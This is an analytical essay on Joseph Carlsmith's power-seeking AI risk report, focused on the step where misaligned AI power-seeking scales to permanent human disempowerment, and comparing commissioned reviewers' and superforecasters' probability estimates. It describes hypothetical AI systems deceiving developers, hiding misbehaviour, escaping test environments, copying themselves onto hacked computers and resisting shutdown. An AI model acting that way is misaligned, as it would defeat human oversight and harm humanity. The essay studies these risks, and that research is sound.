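# Would AI power-seeking scale to disempowering humanity? Carlsmith's 40 percent and his reviewers' estimates

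## The claim that AI power-seeking would scale, and the 40 percent given to it

Some people who study artificial intelligence worry that humanity could lose control of it for good. In one version, companies and governments build AI systems that outperform the best people at things like science, strategy and persuasion, and some of these systems pursue goals that nobody meant to give them. Those systems gather power, because power helps with almost any goal, until humans no longer decide anything that matters. People might survive this, but researchers would still call it an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures humanity could still realistically have.

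The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined this worry while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), he split it into six claims and gave each a probability. He published the report in April 2021 and posted a lightly updated version to the preprint server arXiv in 2022. The fifth claim is that harmful power-seeking by AI systems would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. He gave that claim a probability of 40 percent, and the reviewers Open Philanthropy commissioned disagreed widely about it.

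The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if someone tried to turn it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. The bar for an APS system is lower than the one for "superintelligence". Carlsmith deliberately included systems that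 might not be all that threatening, even in large numbers, which matters for the fifth claim.

Misaligned power-seeking means that an AI system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Power here means anything that helps many kinds of agents reach many kinds of goals, such as money, computing capacity or influence over officials. The argument does not cover a dictator who seizes a country with the help of an AI that is doing what its owner wants.

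### The six claims

Every number after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that one thing happens assuming certain others already have. A given house is very unlikely to burn down this year, but much more likely to if its kitchen is already on fire. The right-hand column below shows the running product of Carlsmith's numbers.

| Claim (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier claims | Chance that every claim so far is true |
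|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars) | 65% | 14% |
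| 5. This power-seeking grows, in total, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5 percent. He would add a percentage point or two for routes to disempowerment in which one of the claims is false, such as a lab deploying a dangerous system by accident. He also acknowledges the objection that multiplying the probabilities of many steps lowers the answer almost regardless of the subject.

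With the other five numbers fixed, each ten points added to the fifth claim's probability raises the total by about 1.3 points. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith about everything else would get a total of 1.3 percent if they put the fifth claim at 10 percent, and nearly 12 percent if they put it at 90.

Carlsmith gives a 40 percent chance that AI power-seeking would scale to disempowering humanity if his first four claims are true. In that case, AI systems have already sought power against their makers' wishes and done more than a trillion dollars of damage. For comparison, he notes that Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, the Chernobyl nuclear accident about $770 billion, and Covid-19, by one estimate, $16 trillion in the United States alone. The fourth claim, which can be called high-impact failure, therefore describes a very bad event, or several smaller ones, whose total damage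 is of a size the world has absorbed before.

The fifth estimate also assumes that early warnings have not done enough. Carlsmith gives a 35 percent chance that the fourth claim is false, partly because he expects people to see a good number of smaller failures first and perhaps act on them. Anyone confident that governments and companies would act should lower their estimate for the fourth claim. But the fifth estimate assumes the fourth claim is true, which would mean this confidence was at least partly misplaced. That is a reason to make the fifth estimate higher than one's first instinct. A trillion-dollar disaster would also be a stronger warning than any before it, which is a reason to make the estimate lower.

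David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the whole argument, questions whether AI systems would want that much power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So even if power is useful to AI systems, the argument must still show that they would probably pursue it far enough to disempower humanity for good, and he finds that the standard arguments do not show this. He grants that training will miss some faulty goals, but thinks nobody has given good reason to expect faults that severe.

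Thorstad uses this argument against the third and fourth claims, about alignment and power-seeking, but it also applies to the fifth. A system might seek slightly too much, do expensive damage in getting it, and seek nothing further. Carlsmith notes a similar possibility, that developers might train out the most egregious behaviour, such as directly harming people, while other misaligned power-seeking remains. A reader persuaded by the bank example has to decide which claim's probability to lower, and should avoid lowering two of them for the same reason.

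### Why the damage might keep growing

Carlsmith is concerned about AI systems that would skillfully work against people trying to contain the harm they cause. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. Similarly, an AI system that causes harm without seeking power can do only as much as its existing position allows, and it will not resist being shut down. He therefore finds it hard to see how people would fail to contain such a system before the harm became existential.

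Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice misaligned power-seeking and stop it. Some correction would be easy, as when a lab sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and switches it off. It would be much harder to correct a system that has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and left copies of itself on them.

Older writing on AI risk often made the danger depend on a dramatic take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability. Carlsmith separates five kinds of take-off that people run together: one that is very quick, one that breaks sharply from past trends, one that leaves a single actor far ahead, one in which AI speeds up AI research in a feedback loop, and one in which a particular system keeps improving itself. Progress could, for example, be quick and still follow the existing trend, with several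 companies at similar levels throughout. He thinks each of the five could make an important difference to the risk, but that serious risk does not require any of them.

His reason is that disempowerment depends on where humans end up, not on whether one AI system or ten thousand hold the power instead. Chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single person or institution rules the Earth. In a multipolar world, where many actors and many AI systems hold comparable power, the systems could compete and bargain with each other while people lost their influence. Carlsmith describes the human position as "tenuous" once basically all of the most capable APS systems are seeking power in misaligned ways and those systems drive and control most scientific, technological and economic growth, however quickly that happens.

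The two conditions are demanding, though, and a trillion dollars of damage could happen without either. Carlsmith also considers what could get in a system's way. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still not outperform a large organisation with good AI of its own. Its hacking skill matters only relative to cyberdefences, which will have improved too. More computing power would help it run more copies of itself, but chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large building projects are hard to hide. It may also have to contend with other misaligned systems. He calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", especially on a large scale. But he also considers that copies of one system might coordinate much better than human groups do, and that a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling people things they want.

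### Warnings, and what people do about them

Weaker systems are worse at judging when they will get caught, so Carlsmith expects people to see misaligned power-seeking in them first. These early, survivable failures are warning shots. A system that lies to its developers or tries to escape a test environment is direct evidence that its training methods have not worked, and the earlier this happens, the more time researchers have to respond.

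He has three reasons for doubting that this would be enough. First, developers may notice a problem without solving it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. Second, warnings may become rarer as systems improve, whether or not anyone has fixed the underlying fault, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts would fail. People could then conclude that the early trouble came from a lack of intelligence and that smarter systems no longer have the problem. The period of clumsy, visible misbehaviour might also be very short, because a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand why it should avoid getting caught. Third, some companies or governments would continue despite knowing the danger, for profit or for fear of a rival.

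He compares that last point to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the subject reached high levels of government in the late 1960s, scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and the problem was still growing when he wrote. He concedes that the cases differ, because harm from an AI system could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. That difference seems to matter quite a lot at the fifth step, because by then someone's product has already caused damage.

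Carlsmith finds it plausible that failures would escalate for some time, with AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that people would contain each one. Bad incidents would also lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. A sufficiently frightening one could lead to coordinated bans on certain automated systems that seem out of the question today. Humanity has shown some restraint with other technologies. Nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely left human cloning alone. He calls these processes corrective feedback loops, and says they could well be enough to avert catastrophe.

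Several things could prevent people from correcting AI failures as they appear. If AI capabilities rise very fast, perhaps because AI systems do much of the research, people get less experience with each kind of failure before the next arrives. A lead of a few months also becomes a bigger advantage. If capabilities rise gradually, the failures may still continue because nobody has found a way to make systems safe without making them more expensive or weaker. Cautious actors then fall behind, including those trying to use well-behaved AI systems to catch badly behaved ones.

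Deception could also continue after deployment. A misaligned system may behave well for years because openly trying to seize power is not worth the risk, then change course when its chances improve. Carlsmith gives the example of other misaligned systems having thrown civilisation into disorder, which is close to what the fourth claim assumes. So the trillion-dollar disaster, which ought to provoke the strongest human response, might also lead systems that had caused no trouble to try to seize power.

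Shutting down the system that caused the latest incident would leave all of this in place. Carlsmith thinks an adequate response will probably have to address one or more of the causes: the technical difficulty of building APS systems that do not seek power, the strong incentives to use APS systems anyway, and the number of actors able to take the risk. He says it would be unsurprising if this proved difficult.

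He also considers an outcome between correction and disempowerment, in which people cannot dislodge a misaligned system, or will not accept the consequences of doing so, and end up sharing power with it. This would not meet the fifth claim, since humans would still have some power. He doubts that it would last, because a system with long-term goals that has taken power once would have reason to take more.

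Carlsmith explains the 40 percent itself in only a few sentences. He says that a trillion dollars of damage is very different from the disempowerment of everyone, and that the first need not lead to the second, especially if take-off is slow. He also says that in a world with this much damage, and with the earlier claims true, "things are looking dire". The world might respond effectively at that point, but he thinks this is far from certain. He doesn't derive 40, as opposed to 25 or 60, in the section on correction. The number is his judgment after long and careful thought, and he asks readers to hold it lightly.

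### How his estimate has moved

Carlsmith tested the total by putting in low and high values for each claim, and it ranged from about 0.1 percent to about 40 percent. His central guess varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. His high value for the fifth claim must have been above 40 percent, probably by a wide margin, because at 40 percent the total could reach 40 percent only if he were certain of the other five claims.

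In May 2022 Carlsmith added notes to the report saying that his probabilities had shifted and his overall estimate was now above 10 percent. The notes do not give new values for the separate claims. A year later, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he explained the change mostly in terms of his overall confidence rather than correction or any other single step. He had put 65 percent on APS systems arriving by 2070 and 5 percent on catastrophe, which implied that if the systems arrived, he would be about 92 percent confident that things would turn out fine. When he imagined facing a machine that could outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he did not expect to feel that confident, and he decided that 5 percent had been too low.

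One objection is that fear felt up close may be a poor guide. A person with a flying phobia who knows that his estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once he is on the plane should not raise it in advance. Carlsmith accepts that this is a judgement call, but he trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He says that new evidence between 2021 and 2022 may have justified the doubling, and that he may simply have been wrong the first time.

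This doesn't help much in deciding what the fifth number should now be. To reach 10 percent by changing only that number, he would have had to raise it from 40 to about 78 percent. He would more likely spread the increase over several claims, but that is a guess.

He gave his next public figure in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), when he left to help write the document that sets out the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. He gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This estimate has no 2070 deadline or list of steps, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but it fits with a figure above 10 percent. He also reported that he had become more pessimistic after spending a good part of a year writing down the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence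 safe. He summarises the plan as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us. He does not believe that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan.

He also named a solution that would work in principle. Governments and companies could make sure, through coordination and enforcement, that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He has since written an essay on the idea, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Restraint would address two of the causes he listed in 2021, the incentives to press ahead and the number of actors free to do so, but it would have to happen before the disaster that his fifth claim starts from.

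## The commissioned reviewers' estimates

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations project. When he posted the draft, in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he described the views in it as his own and as "rough, unstable". Open Philanthropy then solicited reviews, partly to help him improve the next version. On 16 December 2021 Carlsmith published them on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with a summary table and his replies to many of the points. He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, bringing the public total to twelve. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

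The twelve reviewers are not a random sample. Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and David Thorstad are academic philosophers, and Thorstad is a sceptic of the power-seeking argument. Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda worked on AI safety, and Lifland is a forecaster. Carlsmith identifies the two anonymous reviewers only as a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, called himself "less steeped in the AI debate". Ben Garfinkel (2021), in a review with the same title, said he had read earlier drafts and discussed the subject with Carlsmith. Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, wrote that he and his colleagues had criticised a draft. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about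 AI.

### The questions

Soares sent free-form comments. The other reviewers answered a standard form of twenty questions. For each of the six claims, they read a summary of Carlsmith's argument, said whether it persuaded them, and gave a rough probability. At the end they gave an overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 and any comments on Carlsmith's own numbers.

Open Philanthropy told the reviewers that short answers were fine and that it wanted "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim". A footnote explained what a probability should mean. If you think Kanye West has less than a 10 percent chance of being the next president, for example, you would rather bet $10,000 on one face of a ten-sided die than on West.

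For the disempowerment step, reviewers took the first four claims as true and estimated the chance that, by 2070, misaligned AI systems would gain so much power that nearly all humans lost theirs for good. The question asked about the systems' power-seeking "in aggregate", which covers the case in which many systems each take some of the power.

Just before this question, reviewers read a summary of Carlsmith's argument that leaned towards worry, and they had already seen his 40 percent in the report. It is hard to know how much this pulled their answers towards his. Aschenbrenner wrote "20%? (vs. Joe's 40%)" on this step, but accepted Carlsmith's figures for alignment difficulty and high-impact failure. Four of the twelve reviewers gave exactly his 80 percent for the claim about incentives. Disempowerment is the only one of the six claims on which no reviewer repeated his number. The reviewers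 therefore seem to have reached their own estimates on this step, though some of their other numbers may reflect Carlsmith's opinion.

### The numbers

The table below is sorted by the disempowerment estimate. The first two columns of figures are conditional probabilities, and the last is each reviewer's overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Overall risk |
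|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | 95% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *40%* | *5%* |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
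| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | above 80% | far below 1% | below 0.001% |

Soares's row combines two different answers. He preferred a three-claim version of the argument and gave its claims 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. The last of those claims covers everything from the deployment of misaligned systems to existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith's public summary merges Soares's later steps in the same way. Near the end of his comments, Soares also estimated the six-claim version "off the cuff to 5% precision", giving 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to about 69 percent. The two 95s in his row come from that list, so they are probably the least considered numbers in the table. He thought both results were too low.

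The overall figures do not always equal the product of the six answers. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. Lifland's 30 percent is the product of his answers, and he would estimate 35 or 40 percent for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including ones that do not fit the six claims.

The anonymous computer scientist's answers are hard to interpret. Carlsmith notes in his summary that this reviewer may have misread the sixth claim, because they put the chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at far below 0.1 percent. Very few people believe that. The reviewer may have forgotten to assume the earlier claims and estimated the chance of the whole disaster instead. If so, their very low estimate for disempowerment may have the same cause. Their first answer is also ambiguous, since it could mean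 above 99 percent or above 0.99 percent.

Eight of the twelve reviewers gave a higher probability of disempowerment than Carlsmith did. The median is 57 percent, halfway between Nanda's 64 and the 50 that Levinstein and Tarsney both gave. Excluding Soares because his estimate was so hasty lowers the median to 50, while excluding the computer scientist instead raises it to 64. Both are above Carlsmith's 40, but the individual estimates are so spread out that the exact median doesn't mean much.

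### High on this step, low overall

A reviewer can give a high number for disempowerment and still worry very little about AI. Wallace gave 75 percent and the software engineer gave 90, yet both put the overall risk at 2 percent, for different reasons. Wallace thought there was only a 10 percent chance that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070. If we assume someone can and keep his other answers, his total rises from about 2 percent to about 17. For a reader who thinks such systems are coming soon, Wallace's other answers therefore imply a fairly high risk.

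The same assumption makes almost no difference to the software engineer's total, because this reviewer already put 90 percent on APS systems arriving. The engineer's low estimate is the 10 percent for high-impact failure. According to Carlsmith's summary, the engineer was optimistic that warning shots and corrective feedback would prevent such failures, which means catching the problem before it does a trillion dollars of damage. If people failed to do that, the engineer expected humanity to be disempowered.

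Nearly every reviewer with a low total gives a low probability to at least one claim, but they differ on which one. Wallace's is on timelines and the engineer's is on high-impact failure. Garfinkel's lowest is 15 percent on alignment difficulty. As a result, multiplying the group's median for each claim gives a much higher total than the median reviewer's. On Soares's six-claim list, the median is at least as high as Carlsmith's number for the first five claims, and 90 percent against his 95 for the sixth. Those six medians multiply to about 13 percent, but the median of the reviewers' overall figures is just under 3 percent, which is lower than Carlsmith's 5.

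I don't think either number represents the reviewers' view. The 13 percent is what a reviewer would get by holding the middle opinion on every question, and no actual reviewer does. The 3 percent depends heavily on each reviewer's most optimistic answer, because a single small probability makes the whole product small.

Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the three highest totals, and all three differ most from Carlsmith, proportionally, on the disempowerment step. The product of Soares's six numbers is about 13 times Carlsmith's, with disempowerment contributing a factor of 2.4, alignment difficulty 2.25, and each of the other steps less than 1.5. The reviewers with totals below Carlsmith's are less consistent, and their largest gap is usually on another step: timelines for Aschenbrenner and Wallace, alignment difficulty for Garfinkel and Thorstad, and high-impact failure for Tarsney and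 the software engineer.

### How much the step matters by itself

Combining each reviewer's figure for disempowerment with Carlsmith's other five numbers isolates the effect of their disagreement about this step. Carlsmith's other numbers multiply to 0.128, so Thorstad's figure gives 0.128 × 0.005, or about 0.06 percent, and Kokotajlo's gives 0.128 × 0.95, or about 12 percent. People who agreed about every other step could therefore reach final estimates that differ by a factor of 190.

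Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist account for most of that range. The other ten reviewers' estimates run from Aschenbrenner's 20 percent to the 95 percent of Kokotajlo and Soares. Substituting these for Carlsmith's 40 percent would put his total between 2.6 and 12 percent. That is still a big difference if you are deciding how much effort to spend on the problem, but it is less than a factor of five.

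This step is also not the main reason Thorstad's total is so small. Accepting Carlsmith's 40 percent for disempowerment would have raised it from 0.00002 percent to about 0.002 percent. Replacing only Thorstad's 0.1 percent for alignment difficulty with Carlsmith's estimate would have raised it about five times as much, and replacing both would have brought it to about 0.7 percent.

The second calculation addresses a problem that Garfinkel raised. He found it hard to judge high-impact failure and disempowerment separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean a pandemic, a financial crash, or a policy that slightly slows economic growth, and some of these would be much more frightening signs of what comes next. He would rather have skipped the fourth claim and estimated disempowerment directly. Carlsmith conceded some ambiguity in his reply, and added that AI systems might outgrow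 human institutions without doing any "damage".

Multiplying the two answers gives roughly the number Garfinkel wanted, the chance that both things happen given only the first three claims.

| Reviewer | Chance of both high-impact failure and disempowerment | Carlsmith's total with this reviewer's disempowerment number |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 90% | 12% |
| Kokotajlo | 86% | 12% |
| Lifland | 72% | 10% |
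| Wallace | 71% | 9.6% |
| Nanda | 40% | 8.2% |
| Levinstein | 40% | 6.4% |
| *Carlsmith* | *26%* | *5.1%* |
| Tarsney | 20% | 6.4% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 3.9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 13% | 2.6% |
| Anonymous 1 | 9% | 12% |
| Thorstad | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| Anonymous 2 | below 1% | below 0.1% |

The median of the joint estimates is 30 percent, against Carlsmith's 26, with six reviewers above him and six below. Most of the group's apparent pessimism about disempowerment, 57 percent against his 40, disappears in the joint estimates because people were optimistic about different steps. Aschenbrenner and the software engineer put disempowerment alone at 20 and 90 percent, but their joint estimates are 13 and 9 percent, which makes the engineer slightly more optimistic overall.

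The median of 30 percent is fragile because it is the midpoint between Tarsney's 20 and the 40 of Levinstein and Nanda, with no estimates in between. One more reviewer on either side would have moved it to about 20 or 40. The even split around Carlsmith, with few reviewers near him, is more robust.

### The reviewers' main objections

Aschenbrenner accepted that APS systems could do damage on the scale of climate change, noting that a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of harm without powerful AI. He doubted that such damage would lead to a takeover, because the misaligned systems would face rivals, cyberdefences and physical limits on computing power. He thought the case for doom requires either a sudden leap in capability or many systems deceiving people in the same way for years, and he wanted much more work on how likely these scenarios are.

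His 20 percent is for a slightly narrower claim than Carlsmith's. Aschenbrenner mostly counted only disempowerment that would be catastrophic, leaving out cases where people don't much mind letting a slightly misaligned AI run things. His example was an AI that maximises GDP and neglects opera. He then gave only 50 percent to the sixth claim, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, partly because many takeovers would be of this mild kind. That seems to count the same reason twice. He also had a separate reason, that an AI's values might turn out better than ours. But if the mild cases are already excluded, his 50 percent should be higher, and his total would be somewhere between 0.5 and 1 percent.

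Garfinkel mainly disagreed with the third claim, alignment difficulty, over how readily a flawed system would seek power. He described an AI trained with human feedback to avoid both violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". If training included only one such door and the system learned to avoid only that one, it would misbehave at a new fire exit but still refuse to hurt anyone. He also pointed out that some failures are natural for a technology and others are not. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but no sensible way of making trousers produces exploding ones. He thought it was an open question where an AI that kills everyone falls between these two cases.

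Carlsmith liked both examples and agreed that things would look much better if power-seeking turned out to be an unnatural failure. He worried about systems that behave well in training because they have worked out that it benefits them. For the disempowerment step, Garfinkel had to assume that his best reason for optimism had failed, and he still gave 30 percent. He added that he was unsure which outcomes would count as disempowerment.

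Lifland objected to Carlsmith's framing of the problem. In a strategy board game, he said, good players look for positions from which they will probably win, and people thinking about AI should do the same. A safe position would be one in which no actor anywhere is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He argued that asking how a particular system might cause a catastrophe makes it easy to forget how many actors there are, and so to give estimates that are too low. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a safe position matters, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future overall would bring in too many other things, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

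For the remaining reviewers, Carlsmith's summary gives their objections in brief:

- **Kokotajlo** put even odds on APS systems by 2030. He thought much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, saw many ways in which suitable ones might not come, and expected a poor response from civilisation.
- **Levinstein** wanted more on the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, on people handing power over voluntarily, and on human advantages other than intelligence.
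- **Nanda** thought Carlsmith treated decisions to deploy AI too much as rational cost-benefit analysis, with too little about bias. He would have made warning shots a separate step.
- **Tarsney** was somewhat more hopeful about avoiding high-impact failures. He also found it plausible that, in worlds where AI systems disempower people, people should have given them power and did not.
- **Thorstad** wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power, and was sceptical of permanent disempowerment.
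- **Wallace** expected APS systems to take longer. He suspected that anyone who understands how to build them will also understand a good deal about their goals.
- **The software engineer** thought the comparison with climate change misleading, because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems.
- **The computer scientist** thought Carlsmith neglected the links between catastrophes from misaligned AI and catastrophes from people misusing it, and suggested that warning shots might come from misuse.

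Soares had two complaints relevant to this step. He expected few failures to cost a trillion dollars and still leave people able to recover, and he expected society to waste the warning if one came. He also raised the objection to multiplying many steps known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replied that most of the gap between them came from many moderate differences in optimism, which add up. He was sympathetic to the first complaint, and said he had been thinking for a while about revising his estimate for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment may overlap more than he had allowed.

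## Superforecasters' estimates of the same step

In 2022, Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, recruited 21 superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. Superforecasters are people with a strong measured record of predicting things like elections and wars. The FTX Future Fund, a charity tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, first funded the project. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a $231,000 contract.

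The superforecasters filled in the same survey as the commissioned reviewers, plus a question about the multiple-stage fallacy, which asked whether their multiplied answers differed from a direct guess. Ten of the 21 were labeled "AI expert" and the other eleven "non-expert". They each worked alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their forecasts, and where other superforecasters added their own judgments. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

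| Claim | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
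| Overall risk by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final panel was more worried than Carlsmith about the first three claims. Its medians imply a chance of about 42 percent that all three are true, compared with 21 percent from his estimates. The panel was far more optimistic from the fourth claim on.

The panel differs most from Carlsmith on the disempowerment step. Replacing his 40 percent with the panel's 5 percent, and keeping his other numbers, lowers his total from 5.1 percent to about 0.6 percent. Replacing only his figure for high-impact failure would lower it to 2 percent, and replacing only his figure for catastrophe would lower it to 2.2 percent. The commissioned reviewers' median for disempowerment was 57 percent, so Carlsmith's number lies between those of two groups who read the same report and answered the same question.

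### The range of individual answers

Individual superforecasters' estimates of disempowerment ranged from zero to 70 percent in the first round. Twelve of the 21 said 10 percent or more, and three of those said 40 or more. Eight were below 5 percent. So the 5 percent in the final column doesn't reflect what most of the original forecasters estimated when they worked alone.

Seventeen of the superforecasters made their reviews public, but the two with the highest estimates for disempowerment, 70 and 50 percent, did not. The public reviews therefore leave out the superforecasters whose estimates for this step were closest to those of the pessimistic commissioned reviewers.

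The forecasters look much less divided on the joint chance of high-impact failure and disempowerment. Carlsmith's figure is 26 percent, and all 21 superforecasters were below it, with a median of 1.6 percent and a maximum of 21 percent. They were optimistic at different steps. The forecaster who gave 50 percent for disempowerment, for example, had given only 2 percent for high-impact failure.

Between September and May, the panel's estimate for disempowerment fell by more than half, while its overall risk estimate tripled. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in those months, which may explain why forecasters came to think APS systems were more likely. The drop in the disempowerment estimate is harder to explain. The forecasters may have persuaded each other, but some of the drop could come from the superforecasters who joined later.

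### Why the medians do not multiply

Multiplying the panel's six final medians gives 0.2 percent, a fifth of the panel's own 1 percent estimate of the overall risk. The September medians multiply to 0.9 percent, three times the September median of 0.3 percent for the overall risk.

As with the commissioned reviewers' medians, each median can come from a different person, so their product may not match anyone's view. Some forecasters also didn't get their overall figure by multiplying their answers. One AI expert's six answers multiply to about 0.4 percent, but that person put the overall risk at 15 percent.

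The panel's answers don't fit together well enough to treat its median of 5 percent for disempowerment as a precise belief. If its other five medians and its overall figure of 1 percent are right, the number for disempowerment would have to be about 24 percent. The mismatch could come from any of the other numbers, though, so it isn't evidence that the superforecasters believed 24 percent.

The 40 percent for the last claim is also odd, because it means the median superforecaster thought permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record gives no special authority. Perhaps some forecasters had in mind mild kinds of disempowerment, in which AI systems run things and people live well. But counting those scenarios should have raised their estimate for disempowerment,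 which was low. Others may have forgotten to assume that the earlier claims were true. One of the AI experts gave 0.1 percent both for disempowerment and for disempowerment being a catastrophe, which is easier to explain as a slip than as a moral view.

Good Judgment also asked the forecasters a simpler question, without the six steps. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, what is the chance that losing control of it would end humanity, or drastically curtail its potential, by 2200? The median answer was 6 percent, close to the risk of about 8 percent by 2070 that Carlsmith's original numbers imply if APS systems arrive. But the panel's estimate covers an extra 130 years. The two estimates also assume different technology, since the same panel thought AGI only 40 percent likely by 2070 and APS systems 80 percent likely.

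### Why the sceptics were sceptical

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups discussed their forecasts for four months, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither materially changed the other's forecasts. One participant later objected that there had been barely any arguing, at least in their subgroup.

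The institute answered that kind of complaint with a smaller and much more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited eleven people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, starting with names from Open Philanthropy staff.

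The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century could be the most important in history. Then the two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and had to summarise that person's views before the two looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end the groups could describe each other's arguments well.

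Almost nobody changed their mind, though. The sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

The sceptics disagreed mainly because they expected AI to take longer to far exceed people in every relevant domain, systems to develop goals that lead to human extinction less often, and society to respond better to danger. They also thought that even an advanced AI would find it difficult to kill everybody, since some people live in very remote places. That difficulty has little bearing on Carlsmith's fifth claim, because people can lose all their power without dying. How often systems develop dangerous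 goals is also mostly irrelevant to it, because his earlier claims already assume that systems have gone badly wrong. The sceptics' expectations about timing and society's response do apply to the fifth claim. So does some sceptics' point that an AI that can do nearly all mental tasks would still need bodies, or people, to run a mine or a power station.

The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many logical steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for prediction.

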